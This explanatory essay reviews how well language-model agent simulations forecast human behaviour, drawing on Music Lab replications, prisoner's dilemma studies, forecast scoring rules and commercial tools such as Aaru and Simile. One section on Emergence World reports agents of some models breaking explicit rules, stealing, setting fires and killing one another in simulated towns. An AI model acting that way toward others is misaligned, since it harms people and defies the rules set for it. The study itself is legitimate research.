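A single run with a thousand agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours (Itkin, 2026, *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*). At $30 a run, estimating a 50% probability to within one percentage point would cost about $290,000. Runs with small models and short games cost much less. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) made 9,115 runs of 12 freely downloadable models on one consumer graphics card. His benchmark, SILICA, uses five games with known results for human players.

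Itkin makes more runs practical by replacing the language model with a simple formula. He asks the model a few hundred to a few thousand questions, fits a formula with 2 to 12 parameters to its answers, and uses the formula to compute the agents' decisions on a laptop. This works well when every agent reacts to the same number, such as the national inflation rate, because the error then shrinks with the square root of the number of agents. When agents react to their own neighbours or community, the error can stop shrinking, because one average agent can't represent groups that see different things. Even a formula that matched the language model perfectly would reproduce any differences between the model and people.

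### Music Lab without people

In the Music Lab experiment, separate crowds of people chose from the same songs, so its results can be used to check whether language-model societies diverge as much as human ones. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) recreated the experiment with 13 models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have read about them, and gave the agents titles and lyrics instead of sound. Each agent had a persona with favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and recommended any number of the four.

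Each model played the agents in 17 worlds. In one world, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing anyone else's recommendations. In eight worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received, with the songs in random order. Another eight worlds of 720 listed the most recommended songs first. There were 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 across all models.

To measure how far the counts pulled agents away from their independent choices, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

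D = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is a song's share of recommendations in a world with counts, q is its share when agents chose alone, and the sum covers all 48 songs. The models' divergence averaged about nine times the human figure when the titles were in random order and four times when the most recommended songs came first.

Those ratios overstate the difference, because D grows roughly with the square of the shift. If two songs would each get half the recommendations without counts, a shift to 60% and 40% gives a D of 0.020, and a shift to 80% and 20% gives 0.193. The second shift is three times as large as the first, but its D is more than nine times as large.

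Unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, is easier to compare. When agents chose alone, it was close to zero for every model and slightly lower than for people. When agents saw counts, all 13 models were more unpredictable than people if the titles were in random order, and ten were if the most recommended songs came first. In both cases, the eight models that answer without reasoning first were on average more than twice as unpredictable as people. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, averaged only modestly above the human level. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly below the human level when the most recommended songs came first.

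In 15 of 16 worlds, human listeners had moved back towards the songs people liked when choosing independently. The language-model agents did so much less consistently. When the most recommended songs were listed first, the agents' average change was close to zero, and some worlds moved further from the independent choices. A forecaster who used these agents might therefore expect early luck to last longer than it does among people, although a longer experiment might have shown the agents moving back too.

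Some of the gap may come from differences between the two experiments. People heard the songs, downloaded them and decided how many to try, while every agent assessed exactly four. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents assess 12, both divergence and unpredictability fell, though the main patterns remained. A song's position on the page also influenced people's choices much more, and hardly affected most models. The human response to popularity itself may therefore be weaker than assumed in the comparison, which would make the true gap larger. Only an experiment in which people and models do the same task could show how large it is.

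### Similar agents in very different worlds

Other researchers complain that language-model agents vary too little. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this the "average persona". A language model learns to predict likely text, which favours common responses over unusual ones. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 picked the same popular numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose the numbers in between much less often. Of the 21 simulation studies Wu and colleagues reviewed, 14 compared their averages with some real-world benchmark. Only nine of those also examined variation, and most of them found less than among people.

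This is compatible with the Music Lab result, because agents can be almost identical and still produce very different worlds. Suppose 1,000 identical agents choose between two songs one after another. Left alone, each would pick either song half the time. In the copying model from the human experiments, w is the weight an agent gives to popularity, so an agent picks a song with probability (1 − w)/2 + wx when the song's current share is x. The spread between runs depends heavily on w:

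| Weight on popularity (w) | Standard deviation of a song's final share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 points |
| 0.5 | 4.3 points |
| 0.9 | 29 points |

If half the agents, chosen at random, ignore popularity and the other half give it a weight of 0.9, the standard deviation falls from 29 points to 3.6. Greater variety among agents makes the crowd more predictable here because the independent agents keep correcting the others. A language model that gives every agent the same strong tendency to follow the counts removes that correction.

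Hashemi and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, since each of their worlds used only one model, but one of their checks fits it. Among the models without reasoning, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 made each agent's choices less random but did not reduce the overall difference between worlds.

In other tasks, similar agents make the spread too narrow. SILICA includes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two players choose ten times whether to cooperate or to betray each other for a higher payoff. People in comparable experiments cooperate 20% to 50% of the time, and none of the 12 models had an average in that range. Six of the models had the same cooperation rate in all 30 runs, to two decimal places. Five of those always cooperated and one never did. For each of these six, the standard error calculated from repeated runs would be zero, even though the cooperation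 rate was wrong.

In the public goods game, the models diverge from people more gradually. Four players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a shared pot, and people usually start near half their money and then give less. Bin Tareaf found that eight of the 11 models with enough data started close to the human contribution, but none was close in the tenth round, and seven ended up contributing more than at the start. Checking only the first round would have missed the problem in those eight. Under a hand-written rule that players contribute if others do, contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do.

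### One persona, two wordings

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, also used the prisoner's dilemma. They gave GPT-5.2 the same persona in a plain version and a more descriptive one. When two copies of the model played each other, cooperation fell from 98.2% with the plain version to 23.0% with the descriptive one. Across 30 pairs of runs with matching seeds, the difference was 75.2 percentage points (95% interval: 62 to 88).

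Repeating either version would not have revealed this, because a new seed changes only the random draws, ξ, and the prompt's wording is part of the inputs, θ.

Interaction between agents can increase the effect of a prompt's wording. When GPT-5.2 played against four fixed strategies, the same rewrite changed cooperation by an average of 27 points. The change was nearly three times as large when it played against another copy of itself, perhaps because each agent responds to the other's betrayals. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed a larger effect against copies of themselves, but for DeepSeek's model the effect was about 9 points smaller. Testing a prompt on one agent at a time can therefore be a poor guide to its effect in a society of agents.

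In SILICA, presenting the same information differently changed behaviour significantly in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content did so in 56 of 111. But a few of the changes in presentation had large effects. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points. When Bin Tareaf put the personas in a table instead of a sentence, another model's agents went from agreeing on a shared name in 90% of runs to never agreeing. Nobody could have identified these cases in advance by reading the prompts.

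Downes and colleagues examined what happens when someone rebuilds a published simulation from its description. In the original, 24 agents try to agree on one of two letters, and the prompt asks the model to predict, as an outside observer, which letter a player will choose. The rebuilt version settled on M in 35% of 20 runs. When the prompt addressed the model as the player, it settled on M in all 20. Six other versions settled on M in between 30% and 55% of runs. With only 20 runs, those results can't be distinguished from 35%, since the 95% interval for that figure is 18% to 57%. In a review of 28 published simulations, Downes and colleagues found none that fully specified its main call to a language model.

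### Varying the wording and the model

A forecaster can treat the prompt's wording and the choice of model as uncertain inputs and vary them across runs. As with other inputs, spreading the runs over many values is better than repeating a few. Suppose the average outcomes of different reasonable wordings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and repeated runs of one wording have a standard deviation of 10. If the forecaster uses one wording for all 120 runs, the standard error for the average over all such wordings is about 20 points. If the forecaster instead divides the 120 runs among 40 wordings, with three runs each, it falls to 3.3 points.

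The modeller should write the alternative prompts before seeing any results and check that they contain the same information. The prompts should vary the order of the options, the format of the persona and the way they present past events. The modeller should also spend some of the budget on models from different companies. It helps to publish the outcome for each model and wording as well as the average, because an average can hide differences between them. The average for Ye and colleagues' two versions would be 61% cooperation, a rate that neither version produced.

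Running more models doesn't guarantee that the right answer lies near the middle of their results. In the prisoner's dilemma, the 12 models in SILICA cooperated 78% of the time on average, still far above the human range. The models learned from much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. Where human data exist, the forecaster should use them to rule out models and prompts that don't match, then test the rest on different data. But matching individual answers may not be enough. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which choosing prompts and models by how well they matched individual answers did not consistently improve estimates of an intervention's effect.

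### An effect ten times too large

Shirani and Bayati's simulated election got the direction of an effect right but its size badly wrong. It was based on a 2010 Facebook experiment with 61 million people, in which some saw a reminder to vote and others saw the reminder with the faces of friends who had voted. In the simulation, the social version of the message named up to six users the recipient followed who planned to vote.

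Kwok (2025) reports in *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over* that the social message raised turnout among the simulated voters by an average of 3.9%, compared with about 0.4% in the real experiment on Facebook. The plain reminder had much less effect in both. A campaign could have used the simulation to choose the better message, but it would have expected about ten times too many extra votes when deciding whether the message was worth the money.

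Shirani suggests that the agents pay full attention to whatever they see, while a person may read the message, see a friend's post about football and forget the election. However, the simulation greatly underestimated the indirect effect on Facebook users who didn't see the message themselves but had friends who did, perhaps because real friends and spouses matter more to each other than accounts in a feed. Dividing all the simulated effects by ten would therefore make some of them less accurate.

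The Facebook results appeared in 2012, so the language models' training data may also include accounts of them. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for any simulation of a known event, since a model can recognise the situation even when the prompt leaves out names. So matching a famous experiment is weak evidence that the simulation would correctly predict the result of a new one.

Bin Tareaf tested for this kind of memory by changing the rules of a familiar game. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and if the other refuses, both normally get nothing. People often refuse offers below about a third. In the altered version, refusing earns 40 points, so the second player should turn down anything less. Of the 12 models, only the one trained to reason set its limit at 40. Another refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were following human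 habit instead of the new rules. One model accepted every offer, even 10 points. This is a serious weakness, because forecasters usually want to know what people will do under rules they haven't faced before. The models were small, though, and stronger ones may do better.

### Matching individuals doesn't match groups

Zheng and colleagues prove with two small examples that a society of simulated people can behave differently from a real one, even if the simulated people answer every question as real people do.

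In one case, humans and agents hold the same beliefs. Under the old policy, a quarter of each group think cooperation is worthwhile, and under the new policy three-quarters do. Humans who think it worthwhile cooperate and the rest don't, while the agents always cooperate because their training made them helpful. The new policy therefore raises human cooperation by 50 percentage points and leaves the agents' cooperation unchanged.

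In the other example, even individual choices have the same distribution for humans and agents. Two players each pick A or B at random, then choose again. The first player always repeats their choice. The second does too, unless they learn what the first player picked, in which case a human copies it and an agent picks the opposite. Each player still has a 50% chance of choosing A in every round. But revealing the first player's choice raises the chance that two humans match from 50% to 100%, and lowers it for two agents from 50% to zero.

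Zheng and colleagues turned 30 classic social science findings into simulations and ran them with eight language models. They scored each model by the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction. When they asked the best model, GLM-5.3, what each experiment would find, it scored 0.847. When GLM-5.3 played the participants, it scored 0.453, with 66% of results in the right direction, 21% in the wrong direction and the rest showing no effect. All eight models scored lower when simulating participants than when predicting results.

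Some of that gap may come from memorisation, since a model trained on descriptions of a classic experiment can reproduce the result without understanding the behaviour. But including GLM-5.3's own prediction in the prompt didn't significantly improve its simulations. Doubling the number of agents made no significant difference either, while rewording the general instructions moved the score between 0.220 and 0.593. Results were worse where an intervention had to work through more steps, as Zheng and colleagues expected if errors build up. In tasks about networks and communication, the average score was 0.011, so right and wrong directions were almost equally common. Anyone who needs only the direction of an effect might do better to ask the model directly, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

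Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, fitted simple formulas to 9,455 recorded discussions between language-model agents to imitate their behaviour. Knowing the neighbours' opinions helped to predict an agent's next opinion in all 16 settings, but whether it improved forecasts of the whole group depended on the setting. He recommends testing the group forecast directly and comparing it with very simple alternatives. In one test that started after three observed rounds, a two-state formula beat a more detailed one that used the network.

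### Five worlds of ten agents

Emergence World shows how much, and how little, a few expensive runs can support. Akkil and colleagues put ten agents in each of five copies of a town, with the same roles, rules and starting resources, and ran each for 15 days. Agents could vote on laws, write blogs, steal and set fire to buildings, and they died if they ran out of energy. Four worlds used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four:

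| Model | Agents alive at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | Stable government, no recorded crimes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crime rose throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence, all dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little crime, no votes cast |
| Mixture | 3 | Many votes, crime rose and then levelled off |

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times, and these figures come from the one run per world that they chose as representative. They report that the runs of each world followed the same general course, though the numbers varied. They make no statistical claim about which model is better.

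If three runs all end the same way, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a different ending is 63%. After ten such runs, it is still 26%. Three collapses in a row therefore don't show that collapse is nearly certain. The ten deaths in one world also don't count as ten independent results, because the agents affected one another.

A few runs can be enough to establish a large difference. Suppose one model's agents survive in five runs out of five and another's die in five out of five. If the models were the same, five survivals and five deaths would split completely by model only about 0.8% of the time. The contrast between the Claude and Grok worlds could be convincing if Akkil and colleagues reported the number of runs and how each ended.

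Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. Grok's agents broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own world but only 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them, but the mixed world had only three Grok agents, and a single run can't separate the influence of neighbours from luck. The three Gemini agents in that world, which all used the same model, committed 114, 102 and 3 crimes. If either of the first two had behaved like the third, the mixed world's total would have fallen by almost half.

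### The case for simulating people this way

Shirani, who supports the method, says that such simulations "capture the big picture, but they're missing a lot of the detail". Bayati argues that they allow experiments nobody could run in real life, because an election happens only once and some experiments on people would be unethical. He thinks researchers could run thousands of virtual experiments to find promising ideas, then test the best ones properly. An error in the size of an effect matters less for that purpose, provided the simulation ranks the ideas reasonably well.

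Language-model agents can also respond to text, such as the tone of a campaign message or a rumour in a news story, which a hand-written rule can use only after someone has turned it into numbers. Some of the behaviour that emerges also comes from the agents' decisions. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin re-examined a simulated economy known for reproducing two relationships from real economies. The relationship between unemployment and output appeared even when he replaced the agents with a policy that contained no behaviour, so it followed from the accounting. The relationship between unemployment and inflation depended on how the agents chose to work, and appeared only when the language model reasoned before it answered.

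Better models may also behave more like people. In the rebuilt Music Lab, models with higher scores on a general intelligence index tended to diverge less from their independent choices, and GPT-5 was close to the human level when the most recommended songs appeared first. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks to decline further as models improve, but warn that harder tasks and social pressure could bring it back. But the better reasoning models still didn't reliably correct early mistakes, and Zheng and colleagues found the gap between answering and simulating in much newer models such as Claude Sonnet 5.

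Wu and colleagues would accept a simulation whose agents vary too little as evidence about broad patterns, such as whether a group tends to split into camps, but not about exact proportions or what any one person will do. They also want researchers to report how much their agents vary, and to require closer agreement with human data when the question depends on variety, as questions about tipping points do. By that standard, a probability from an ensemble of language-model runs needs more support than most current studies provide. Bin Tareaf reaches a similar view. Of the findings he tested, only the formation of shared names held up under enough changes of wording and model to count as robust, and none matched human behaviour closely enough to support conclusions about people.

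*SocioVerse2* presents a system that can stop a simulation at any step, change one thing in the environment, and continue both the changed and unchanged versions with the same population. This lets a researcher compare outcomes with and without a policy. The system draws on 21 sources of real-world information and shows agents only what was available at the time. The paper uses it to estimate consumer confidence and business activity for months after the language model's training data ended. The model can't have memorised those figures, so they are a fairer test than a famous experiment from 2010.

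## Testing a simulated distribution against what happened

The payment-app company can launch in its town only once. Its modellers gave high adoption a 38% chance. If most of the town ends up using the app, that doesn't prove them wrong, because an outcome with a 38% chance still happens 38% of the time. High adoption would also be only weak evidence for a rival forecast of 62% over theirs, since it is just 62/38, or about 1.6, times as likely under the rival forecast. If the company launched in 100 similar towns and adoption ended high in 60 of them, the 38% forecast would be very hard to defend.

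To test predictive distributions, forecasters therefore need a lot of them, for different places or dates, and a rule for judging them together.

### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, set out the rules of a contest to forecast deaths in armed conflict. In their example, a model gives each of ten cases a 30% chance of at least 100 deaths, and it is well calibrated if three of the ten reach 100. Ten cases are too few to check this in practice, because even with a perfectly calibrated model, exactly three would reach 100 only 27% of the time.

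Calibration alone is easy. One of the contest's baselines (simple forecasts for the entries to beat) draws random months from any country in the past 20 years and uses the same distribution for every country. Hegre and colleagues expect it to be well calibrated for the world as a whole but very poor for any particular country, because it gives Iceland and Ukraine the same risk of war. A useful forecast also needs sharpness, meaning that it concentrates probability on a narrow range. An 80% interval of 20 to 50 deaths is sharper than one of 10 to 100. A single run puts all the probability on one outcome, which is as sharp as a forecast can be, so sharpness helps only if the forecasts stay calibrated.

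Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals, and for 90% intervals it should be about 90%. With 20 independent forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals have a 12% chance of containing all 20 outcomes and a 4% chance of containing 15 or fewer. Estimating the coverage to within five percentage points takes about 140 forecasts.

A rank histogram tests more of the distribution. The modeller sorts the runs in each ensemble and notes where the real outcome falls among them. For example, three runs that ended at 2, 4 and 10 leave four slots: below 2, between 2 and 4, between 4 and 10, and above 10. If the real world behaves like one more run of the model, each slot is equally likely, so after 100 forecasts each should hold 25 outcomes, give or take 8. The ensembles are probably too narrow if too many outcomes land in the two end slots, and too wide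 if too many land in the middle. But a model whose forecasts are too high for half the countries and too low for the rest will also fill both end slots, so it helps to draw separate histograms for different groups.

Forecasts for 50 states in the same week aren't 50 independent tests, because one wave of infection can make all of them wrong together.

### The continuous ranked probability score

To compare forecasters, it is convenient to have one number that rewards both calibration and sharpness. For ensembles, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

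CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the real outcome, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between two draws. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose the ensemble is 2, 4 and 10 and the outcome is 2. The runs miss by 0, 2 and 8, an average of 10/3. The three runs form nine ordered pairs, including each run paired with itself, and the distances within these pairs add up to 32. Half the average distance is therefore 16/9, and the score is 10/3 − 16/9, or about 1.56.

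For a point forecast, the two draws are always the same, so the second term is zero and the score is just the size of the miss. If 2, 4 and 10 really are equally likely, the ensemble does better on average than a point forecast at its mean (5.33) or its median (4):

| Outcome | Ensemble of 2, 4 and 10 | Point forecast of 5.33 | Point forecast of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.56 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
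| 10 | 2.89 | 4.67 | 6.00 |
| Average | 1.78 | 3.11 | 2.67 |

But suppose the outcome is 5, which none of the runs produced. The ensemble scores 3 − 1.78, or 1.22, and the point forecast of 5.33 scores only 0.33. Anyone who judged the two methods on that one case would wrongly choose the point forecast.

Because of the second term in the formula, forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting something other than what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Without the second term, the ensemble would average 3.56 and the point forecast of 4 would average 2.67, so a forecaster who believed in all three outcomes would do better by reporting only the middle one.

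Small ensembles get worse scores. If a model is exactly right, scoring it on n runs instead of its full distribution multiplies its average CRPS by 1 + 1/n. The increase is 1% for 100 runs but a third for three, which matters for language-model simulations that are too expensive to run many times. The conflict contest accepted between 15 and 1,000 draws per forecast, so submitting the minimum would have raised the average CRPS of an exactly right model by almost 7%.

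### Economic forecasts

In 2023, Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published an agent-based model of the Austrian economy at full scale and compared its forecasts with real data they hadn't used to fit it. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) calls it the most influential model of its kind so far and says its forecasts could compete with those of two standard types of model, vector autoregressions and dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models. A vector autoregression predicts each quantity, such as output or inflation, from the recent values of all of them. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model derives its forecasts from equations for how households and firms plan ahead.

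Matching the standard models was an achievement for agent-based modelling, which had for years produced theories of booms and slumps with little testing against data. A finance ministry that only wants a growth forecast still has little reason to switch, though the agent-based model may be more useful for questions about particular industries.

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) tests a newer model on 38 countries. Its baseline is a simple formula that predicts each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's. For Austria between early 2015 and early 2018, the new model predicted consumption well, but it did not predict investment well, and neither did the baseline or the earlier Austrian model. This result covers only one country during a calm period without a recession, so it doesn't show whether the models could predict one.

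The forecasts in that comparison are averages of 1,000 runs, and the main measure is root-mean-square error, which tests a point forecast. The average could be close to the truth even if the runs varied far too little, so a low error doesn't show that the 90% range contains the outcome 90% of the time.

A much simpler model has since done about as well. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) forecasts the same country with about 183,000 times fewer agent steps (the number of agents multiplied by the steps they take). It starts from a table of what each industry buys from the others. The paper concludes that the accuracy comes mainly from this table rather than from the agents' detailed behaviour. The comparison suggests that the elaborate behaviour added little to the forecasts of output. It is weaker evidence that the table explains the accuracy, because vector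 autoregressions are competitive with the full-scale model and normally don't use such a table.

### COVID-19 forecast hubs

Epidemic forecasters have had far more practice at such tests. During the pandemic, teams using many different methods sent weekly predictions of cases, hospital admissions and deaths to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* explains that the hub combined these predictions by taking the median of the teams' values at each quantile.

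The teams sent quantiles instead of runs, so the hubs needed a score that works on intervals. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains how to compute one. For a 90% interval, the score is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower scores are better. An interval of 200 to 600 deaths scores 400 if the outcome falls inside and 1,400 if the outcome is 650. Raising the upper limit by one death adds one point every week but removes 20 points in each week when deaths exceed the limit. Raising it therefore improves the average score until deaths exceed the limit only one week in 20, which is how often they should exceed the top of a 90% interval. The weighted interval score combines several such intervals and approximates the CRPS.

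Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 27 models with a naive baseline centred on the latest weekly death count. About two-thirds of the models beat the baseline. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's combined forecast was the most consistently accurate.

Cases were harder to predict than deaths, which follow infections by several weeks. In the US case forecasts, the 95% intervals contained the reported count less than half the time while cases were climbing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Good coverage in quiet weeks can hide this failure in an overall average, even though hospitals most need the forecast at the start of a wave.

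Most of this record covers very short periods. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* concentrates on forecasts two weeks ahead because earlier forecasts, especially of cases, had performed poorly beyond two weeks. A good score at two weeks is therefore weak evidence that an epidemic model will be accurate over a year.

### Forecasting deaths in war

In the VIEWS contest, 13 teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts of monthly deaths in state-based conflicts. Most came from statistical or machine-learning models, and none came from simulations of individual people, but all had to be distributions. The contest showed that some simple baselines are hard to beat.

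Nobody dies in such a conflict in 87% of country-months, but thousands die in a few. A country where one or two people will probably die and a country with a 1% chance of 120 deaths can both have an average of about 1.2 deaths. Governments and aid agencies care much more about the second country.

Hegre and colleagues scored several baselines on earlier years, using data up to the previous October. The table gives the average CRPS per country and month:

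| Year | No deaths anywhere | Same as last October | Past 12 months as the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 |
| Average | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 |

The first baseline is a point forecast of zero, so its score is the average number of deaths. The third baseline treats a country's last 12 monthly totals as 12 equally likely outcomes. It scores 13% better than the zero forecast overall and 40% better in 2018, but slightly worse in 2022, when Russia's full-scale invasion pushed deaths in Ukraine far above its recent monthly totals.

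The second baseline adds a small random spread around the latest total, with a standard deviation of only 32 for a total of 1,000 deaths. Its very poor score for 2023 probably comes mostly from Ethiopia, where very heavy fighting in October 2022 ended with a truce in November. The baseline forecast October's death toll for every month of 2023, with almost no spread. A single war can decide the ranking in a contest like this, so it helps to look at each year's scores as well as the average.

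More sophisticated methods don't always do better. In an earlier VIEWS competition, where teams predicted changes in the number of deaths, a forecast of no change beat most of the models on common measures. The models tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

### MiroFish against a single call

Several products, some paid and some free, now offer forecasts from language-model agents. MiroFish is an open-source program with the tagline "Predict Anything". The user uploads a description of a situation, and the program creates agents with different personas, has them debate for several rounds, and writes up an answer.

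WPP's *MiroFish* describes a test in which the advertising company's staff wrote a summary of about 4,000 characters covering prices, news and the economic calendar before the US stock market opened. They asked MiroFish whether the S&P 500 index would close higher or lower than the day before, and which five of its stocks would gain most. As a baseline, they sent the same text to Google's Gemini model in a single call.

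Technical problems left only one complete day, 14 May 2026. MiroFish and the single call both predicted that the index would fall, but it rose 0.77%. Neither picked any of the five biggest gainers, and two of the single call's picks weren't in the index.

The result is very little evidence of accuracy, as WPP acknowledges. Five shares picked at random would miss all of the top five about 95% of the time. Estimating to within five percentage points how often either method gets the direction right would take about 385 trading days, or a year and a half. The two methods also seem to have used slightly different versions of Gemini, with the agents running on the lighter one.

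A single call to the language model is still the right baseline, because it shows whether the debate adds anything. In WPP's few usable runs, the debate and the single call always agreed on the direction. To get a probability, WPP would have had to repeat the debate many times with the same summary. It could then have tested that probability by checking, over many days, whether the market rose on about 60% of the days when 60% of debates predicted a rise.

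### Aaru's election forecast

Aaru, a start-up, published probabilities before the 2024 US presidential election. It built at least a thousand agents for each key state, gave them news that the voters they represented might read and asked how they would vote. *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024) listed the results the day before the vote. Aaru gave Donald Trump a 73% chance of winning Arizona and a 62% chance in both North Carolina and Georgia. It gave Kamala Harris 63% in Michigan, 53% in Nevada, 52% in Pennsylvania and 51% in Wisconsin. Trump won all seven states, including the four where Aaru had given Harris the better chance.

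For a yes-or-no event, the CRPS becomes the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Aaru's average over the seven states was 0.226. A forecast of 50% in every state would have scored 0.25, so Aaru did slightly better than that, despite favouring the wrong candidate in four states. Because polling errors tend to be shared between states, the seven results amount to little more than one test.

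Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink told Semafor that "a coin flip is a coin flip" and that the company had done well because it was within the margin of error (*AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election*, 2024). He is right that a forecast close to 50% can't be badly wrong, but for the same reason the result can't support his further claim that Aaru is more accurate than polls. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* objects that a margin of error is meaningless for AI agents. In a poll, it measures how much the result could vary by chance depending on which real people were sampled. Aaru could make that figure as small as it liked by adding agents, without learning anything about voters.

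Three days before the election, Aaru gave Harris a 50.5% chance of winning and Silver Bulletin gave her 48.2%. If two forecasters always differed by those 2.3 points, it would take about 1,800 elections to estimate the candidate's win rate to within that gap.

### What Simile has published

Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers, builds AI "twins" of real people for businesses to survey. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $2 billion and that the pharmacy chain CVS used 400,000 twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile puts its own accuracy at 85% to 99%. Its *The Simulation Company* describes a model in development that "predicts human behavior in any situation".

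The founders' academic research is more modest. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts and survey answers. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of the participants' answers to other questions from a long-running social survey. Always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and people who took the survey again two weeks later matched their first answers 79.5% of the time.

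As a share of people's own consistency, the twins' 72.8% becomes 92%, which sounds nearly perfect, but always guessing the most common answer scores 75% on that scale. The twins covered two-thirds of the distance between the most common answer and the retest, which is a more informative measure. Decision trees, an older statistical method, reached 72.6% without interviews or a language model, although they had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. Huxiu's industry overview *AI开始预测人类* (2026) notes that companies have no common standard for measuring accuracy, so Simile's 85% to 99% is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures and what a simple guess would score.

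The interviews did not improve predictions of choices in economic games played for real money. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the people they represented.

Park and colleagues tested whether twins give the same answers that individuals had already given. The twins didn't influence one another, and the study didn't test predictions of what would happen next in a market or an election. The study is good evidence that twins based on interviews are more accurate than twins based on a list of demographic facts, but a forecaster can't use it to judge a predicted distribution of future outcomes.

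### When the model has read the answers

Past events are convenient tests because their outcomes are known. With an ordinary statistical model, the modeller can withhold all data after a chosen date. But a language model's training data may already include the outcome, as with the Facebook voting experiment, and *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that its agents may simply replay the event.

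Suppose a model has memorized the winners of 60 of 100 past elections and guesses the other 40 at random. It will get about 80% right when tested on those 100 elections, but about 50% right on future ones. Running it many times wouldn't expose the problem, because the runs would all agree on the correct winner of each memorized election, and those forecasts would look sharp and well calibrated.

Aaru invites clients to hand over an old survey, which it reruns without seeing the answers. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a survey by the accounting firm EY in which 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after inheriting. Co-founder Ned Koh says the real figure is 20% to 30%, and Aaru's agents produced a figure of about 40%. The agents may be better than people at predicting what people do, but the real figure existed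 before the test, and a language model could have picked it up from articles about the industry. Silver Bulletin also points out that Aaru and EY's report of such comparisons included no predictions made in advance.

A test period that falls after one model's training data ends may not work for newer models. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes an earlier set of questions whose answers became known between June 2023 and January 2024. Newer models had training data from after that period, so the set was no longer a fair test for them. The benchmark addresses this by continually adding new questions.

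Answers can leak into other kinds of model too. Hegre and colleagues describe one VIEWS entry that used, for each country, whichever length of history minimised its CRPS on the test set. This would inflate its scores for past years but couldn't do so for the following year.

Registering forecasts in advance ensures that forecasters commit to them before anyone can know the outcomes. The VIEWS teams had to submit their distributions for July 2024 to June 2025 by 23 June 2024. The organisers had already named the source of the death counts and the main scoring rule, because forecasters can otherwise choose a favourable measure afterwards. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* repeated its evaluation with a second source of case and death counts and found broadly the same results.

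A public register of forecasts also shows the failures. Roytburg reports that Aaru's simulation of a New York mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes of the final count. She puts turnout at nearly 2 million, which would make the error about 0.1 percentage points. A forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 points would get that close about once in 38 attempts. The result is impressive if Aaru made one forecast but much less so if it made 40, and readers would need a complete list of its forecasts to know how many it made.

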